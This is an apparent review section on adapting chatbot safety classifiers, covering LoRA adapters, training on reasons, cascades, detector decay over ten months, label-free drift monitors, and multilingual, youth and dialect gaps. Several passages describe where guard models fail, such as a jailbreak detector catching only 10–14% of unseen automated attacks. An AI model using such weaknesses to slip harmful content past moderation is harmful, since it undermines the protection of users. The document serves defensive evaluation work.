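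Adapters such as LoRA leave the base model's weights unchanged, but they do not make the adapted classifier better at unfamiliar messages. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the LoRA encoder flagged 37.9% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 27.1% when the researchers trained all the weights. On WildJailbreak, LoRA did worse than full training or about as well in each pair of runs. The researchers had not yet tuned LoRA's learning rate for these runs, so tuning it might narrow the difference.

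Training an adapter for each service need not take much computing time. The researchers trained and tested 30 encoders, half of them with LoRA, in about seven hours in total on consumer graphics cards. Labeling is likely to cost far more, because each adapter needs its own labeled examples.

Setting a separate threshold for each service requires even less labeling, since an operator needs labels only to choose and check the threshold. It works best when a classifier ranks the new service's messages well but flags too many or too few of them. If both false alarms and misses are higher than for an in-domain classifier, the operator needs better training data or a different model.

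### Training on reasons

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, training the decoder to write a reason after its verdict helped more on new sources than on Aegis 2.0. It raised balanced accuracy by about 8 points on ToxicChat and 11 to 13 on WildJailbreak, compared with 1 to 4 on Aegis 2.0. For the LoRA version, it also cut over-flagging on OR-Bench from 66% to 29% and raised the share of toxic prompts caught from 82% to 88%.

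The classifier writes the reason after its verdict, so the reason cannot affect that verdict and the benefit must come from training. To find out what the model learned from the reasons, the researchers replaced them with other text. A fixed sentence of about the same length gave no improvement on Aegis 2.0. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, so part of the benefit depends on a reason matching its prompt.

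Islam and Surdeanu's results support the same conclusion. They tested LEG, which learned to mark unsafe words from GPT-4o-mini's annotations, on six transfers between datasets at two model sizes. It beat a plain encoder in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest gain was ten points, on ToxicChat after training on Aegis 2.0. All the scores use default thresholds, so some of the improvement may come from better-placed thresholds.

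### Using both kinds of model

An operator can also have a small classifier check every message and a large prompted model review only the messages the classifier flags. If a message counts as unsafe only when both models flag it, false alarms on the harmless OR-Bench prompts cannot exceed the prompted model's 2.6%. With the best encoder as the classifier, the pair would catch between 87% and 93% of the toxic prompts, depending on how much the two models' misses overlap. The large model would process only 27% of the harmless prompts.

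These limits follow from the two models' separate error rates on OR-Bench, and the researchers did not test the models together. The arrangement would help less with jailbreaks, because harmful messages that the small model fails to flag never reach the large one. An operator could lower the small model's threshold so that it flags more messages, but the large model would then have more to check.

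## Do the gains last across user groups, languages and time?

Lin and colleagues warn that ToxicChat may not represent chatbot users in general. Its messages come from visitors to one research demo, and Lin and colleagues think busier services such as ChatGPT would better reflect the range of users and languages. Fewer than 1% of the messages, or about 100 at most, are in a language other than English, and about seven of those would be toxic at the dataset's overall rate. Islam and Surdeanu consider the non-English portion too small for judging performance in other languages. The demo was also anonymous, so researchers cannot use ToxicChat to compare error rates by age or dialect. Nor can they use its two weeks of messages to measure how a classifier's accuracy changes over time. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from forum posts, tweets, synthetic conversations or simulated traffic.

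### What can change after training

A chatbot's users may change. If a service for adults becomes popular with teenagers, for example, more of its messages will be about school, bullying and first relationships. Existing users may also start asking for different things as they discover new uses for the chatbot or a new jailbreak spreads on a forum.

The operator may also change its rule for what counts as unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a rule that forbids a chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful.

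Old labels stay correct when new users and new requests arrive, so the operator only has to add new ones. But a new rule makes some old labels wrong, and someone has to find and correct them before the classifier is retrained.

### Decay over ten months

Piet and colleagues tested their jailbreak detector, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on ten months of data from 2023. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in the nine months after its training, at a rate of one false alarm per thousand harmless messages. Versions retrained weekly or monthly on their own labels missed 0.3% in the last month.

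Retraining the detector on its own labels worked less well when it started with only one week of human labels. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a rate of three false alarms per thousand harmless messages.

| Retraining after the first week | With new human labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Every week | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Every month | 99.8 | 95.6 |
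| Every two months | 99.6 | 95.5 |

When the detector started with a full month of human labels and was then retrained weekly on its own labels, it reached 99.8%. The dataset averages about 2,400 messages a month (about 390 of them jailbreaks), or about 540 a week (90 jailbreaks). A few thousand initial labels were therefore enough to keep this detector accurate for the rest of the year, but a few hundred were not.

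The results also depended on the model and the data used for retraining. At ten false alarms per thousand, a model about a third of the size caught 93.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 94.6% after retraining on its own labels and 99.7% after retraining on human labels. When Piet and colleagues retrained the larger model only on the half of each week's messages that it was least certain about, it caught 97.8%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. Uncertain messages are the ones a classifier is most likely to label wrongly.

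Piet and colleagues also tested the self-labelling detector on two types of automated attack missing from the dataset. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

The speed of decay in this experiment depends partly on an assumption about how jailbreaks spread. The harmless messages are real WildChat traffic, but most of the jailbreaks are simulated. The team drew ten a day from an archived website, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing vote counts, and paired them with harmful requests from other datasets. Jailbreaks might spread through a real service faster or slower than they gain votes on a website. Nobody appears to have published the more direct test of training a classifier on human-labelled messages from one chatbot and testing it on messages from the same chatbot several months later.

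Ming and colleagues report that the guard model of Sangfor, a security company, faced 15 new threat scenarios in two months, or about one every four days. Sangfor's staff could previously handle three or four a month. The automated system takes 16 to 24 hours for each update and handled 14 of the 15 without staff taking over. Sangfor noticed these threats among its business customers, so a small general chatbot might need far fewer updates.

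Ordinary questions change over time too. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier of questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Its ROC-AUC rose to about 0.80 after each quarterly retraining but was mostly between 0.65 and 0.70 the rest of the time. The task is unrelated to safety, but the result suggests that changes in what people ask can make a classifier outdated within three months.

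### Noticing a change without labels

An operator who waits for complaints may retrain too late. Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that estimates errors without labels. Two small logistic regressions use the classifier's internal numbers to estimate the probability that a verdict breaks the operator's policy. One checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. If a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it. If the estimated errors stay above their usual level, it raises an alarm and the operator labels some recent messages.

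The monitor was tested on Llama Guard 3 with simulated traffic from WildGuardMix. Ten categories of harm were left out of the regressions' training data, and each was then added to the traffic at a share that rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then about 7,300 items had passed, including about 420 from the new category. All toxic messages make up only 7.1% of ToxicChat, so a rare new harm on a real service could go unnoticed for much longer.

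After an alarm, updating only the two regressions restored the earlier accuracy in 79 of 100 cases within a fixed limit on new labels. In the remaining cases, the classifier itself needed further training.

The same method helped with the new rule about agreeing to harmful requests. On a curated dataset, Llama Guard 3 and another classifier caught violations of this rule at a rate about 12 points lower than for the rules they were trained on. With the regressions, the gap shrank to less than two points. A language model labeled both the training and test data, so the result depends on how well that model applied the policy.

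### From English to other languages

Classifiers trained mainly on English can fail in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guard models on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark. The table shows F1 scores for WildGuard, trained on English data, and PolyGuard, trained on 17 languages (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, *PolyGuard*, 2025).

| Language | WildGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
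| English | 0.939 | 0.912 |
| Chinese | 0.806 | 0.891 |
| Spanish | 0.803 | 0.890 |
| Japanese | 0.531 | 0.902 |
| Indonesian | 0.415 | 0.746 |
| Arabic | 0.173 | 0.849 |

PolyGuard scored less than three points below WildGuard in English and 68 points above it in Arabic. It also did much better than WildGuard in Indonesian, which is not one of PolyGuard's 17 languages. The two are built on different base models, so the training data may not account for the whole difference.

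PolyGuard's training data has about 1.47 million machine-translated items from WildGuardMix and 430,000 real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which GPT-4o labelled. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model on each part. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models. The last column shows recall on a collection of unsafe examples that includes ToxicChat.

| Training data | F1 on translated WildGuardMix | Average F1 on other multilingual tests | Recall on unsafe examples |
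|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 0.850 | 0.746 | 0.798 |
| Real conversations only | 0.647 | 0.746 | 0.823 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.749 | 0.813 |

A model trained only on real conversations matched the one trained on translations on every multilingual test except translated WildGuardMix, with less than a third as many training items. It scored 20 points lower on translated WildGuardMix, where the model trained on translations had the advantage of in-domain data. Adding real conversations to the translations improved results most on ToxicChat, but that gain was in English and was measured by recall, which ignores false alarms.

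All the multilingual tests use translations or prompts from safety and toxicity benchmarks rather than real chatbot messages in their original languages. So no test has yet measured how much real multilingual traffic improves a classifier for, say, Arabic-speaking users.

A benefit seems plausible because real users' harmful requests differ in topic from translated ones. The most common categories in PolyGuard's real conversations were sex crimes and sexual content, while in WildGuardMix they were non-violent crimes and hate. Translating WildGuardMix doesn't change its mix of topics.

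Translation can also remove what made a message harmful. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that Singapore's government uses. When they added local comments machine-translated into Malay and Tamil to its training data, F1 fell. They suspect that the language model that translated the comments softened toxic ones or misinterpreted their context.

### How many labels a new language needs

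The best evidence on label counts is older and concerns hate speech, mostly in tweets. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned small encoders on random samples of 10 to 2,000 labelled posts in five languages. They compared models trained only on the target language with a multilingual model first trained on 20,000 English examples. Each cell in the table shows macro F1 after 20, 200 and 2,000 labels, averaged over ten samples.

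| Language | Target language only | English first |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50, 0.72, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.75, 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.46, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.47, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.48, 0.66, 0.72 | 0.52, 0.66, 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40, 0.73, 0.79 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.77 |

For models trained only on the target language, going from 20 labels to 200 gave 62% to 85% of the improvement gained by going from 20 to 2,000. Training on English first helped most when there were few labels in the target language. In Portuguese, a model trained first on English and then on 100 Portuguese labels did as well as one trained on 300 Portuguese labels alone.

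Chatbot traffic would require more than 200 labeled messages, because toxic messages are rarer there than hate speech was in these datasets. About 83 of 200 Spanish tweets were hateful, while it would take about 1,200 random ToxicChat messages to find that many toxic ones.

More labels also made some models worse on unfamiliar text. Röttger and colleagues tested every model on about 3,000 cases per language, covering many kinds of hate as well as harmless text chosen to be difficult. In Arabic, as the number of labels rose from 20 to 2,000, the score of the model with English training rose from 0.52 to 0.70 on tweets but fell from 0.60 to 0.31 on these cases. The model had begun to label nearly everything harmless, and the same happened in Hindi. The Arabic and Hindi datasets had the lowest shares of hateful posts, 22.5% and 12.3%, which may be why the models learned to flag very little.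 ToxicChat's share of toxic messages is lower still, so an operator who adds random traffic in a new language should also test the classifier on a curated set in that language.

### Young users

Existing guard models miss many conversations that experts consider risky for young people. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 chatbot conversations from 15 Americans aged 13 to 21 and divided them into 3,999 short exchanges. Three researchers labelled 23% of the exchanges unsafe under a policy that covers harms such as emotional dependence and manipulation. The team then fine-tuned Aegis-Guard-Defensive on these exchanges and more than 8,000 synthetic ones.

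The next table shows results on 2,921 test exchanges, 797 of them real. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Unsafe exchanges missed | Safe exchanges flagged | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard with its own policy | 55% | about 12% | 0.850 |
| Aegis-Guard with the youth policy in its input | 34% | about 23% | 0.856 |
| YouthSafe, after training | 11% | about 21% | 0.943 |

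Giving Aegis-Guard the youth policy reduced its misses but nearly doubled its false alarms. Its AUPRC hardly changed, so adding the policy worked much like lowering its threshold for flagging content. Training cut misses by another two-thirds without adding false alarms.

The improvement was largest for harms that ordinary policies neglect. Existing models all missed more than half of the exchanges involving misinformation or inappropriate advice, while YouthSafe missed 4%. For self-harm, grooming and mental health, Aegis-Guard missed 25% and YouthSafe 12%.

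The real conversations mainly prevented false alarms. Without them in the training data, recall stayed about the same but precision fell from 0.88 to 0.80, which means the share of safe exchanges flagged rose from about 21% to 38%. Even the full model may flag too many safe exchanges for everyday use, because unsafe exchanges make up 63% of the test but only 23% of the real conversations. At 23%, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 0.56.

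Fifteen volunteers cannot represent young people in general, and the same volunteers probably contributed to both the training and the test data. Yu and colleagues did not test YouthSafe under policies meant for adults, and they warn that it could be too sensitive for adults. Most adults would find it odd if a service blocked one exchange labelled unsafe, in which a young user hopes to marry someone and the chatbot is encouraging.

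### Local varieties of English

A classifier may not have learned how some English speakers write. Singlish, spoken in Singapore, mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and one of its ethnic slurs is the abbreviation of a trade agreement. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) trained a classifier on Singaporean forum comments labelled by language models. The classifier missed 19% of unsafe comments, compared with 44% for OpenAI's moderation service, but 37% of its flags were false alarms, compared with 26% for OpenAI's. It ranked comments better overall, with an AUPRC of 0.819 against 0.675. Foo and Khoo expect it to become less accurate as Singlish changes.

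Tan and colleagues compared training data for the second version of LionGuard, keeping the design the same. The average F1 was 0.803 with local comments alone, 0.453 with public English datasets alone and 0.815 with both. Neither version of LionGuard was trained on real chatbot messages, though the second version's training data includes about 2,100 comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot queries.

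Outside Singapore, the evidence comes from safety filters for image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested these filters on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often when they were in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. Typos on a similar scale did not explain the difference, and there was almost no gap for Indian English. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for chatbot messages.

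### When the average hides a group

A classifier's overall score can improve while it gets worse for some users. For example, if one group sent 900 of a service's 1,000 unsafe messages and another sent 100, gains in the first group could outweigh losses in the second.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Caught before training | 630 (70%) | 60 (60%) | 690 (69%) |
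| Caught after training | 765 (85%) | 45 (45%) | 810 (81%) |

Overall recall rises by 12 points, but the classifier now misses 55 of the smaller group's unsafe messages instead of 40. Each group affects the average in proportion to its size:

overall recall = 0.9 × recall for the larger group + 0.1 × recall for the smaller group

A two-point gain for the larger group can therefore hide a loss of up to 18 points for the smaller one. Training on a random sample of traffic makes this more likely, because nine in ten unsafe examples come from the larger group.

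Between versions 1.1 and 2 of LionGuard, average F1 rose from 0.638 to 0.802 on a benchmark with Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions. The Singlish score rose from 0.584 to 0.881, but the Tamil score fell from 0.691 to 0.666. Version 2's training data contained almost no purely Tamil text. However, the small drop could be chance, and Tamil scores rose by more than 45 points on two other Singaporean benchmarks.

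Measuring recall separately for a small group takes many labels. With 100 unsafe messages from the group, a measured recall of 45% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the group sends 5% of all messages and 7.1% of them are unsafe, an operator would have to label about 28,000 random messages to find those 100. Sampling only from the group reduces this to about 1,400. Such sampling is practical for languages, which software can identify automatically, but many services do not know their users' ages or dialects.
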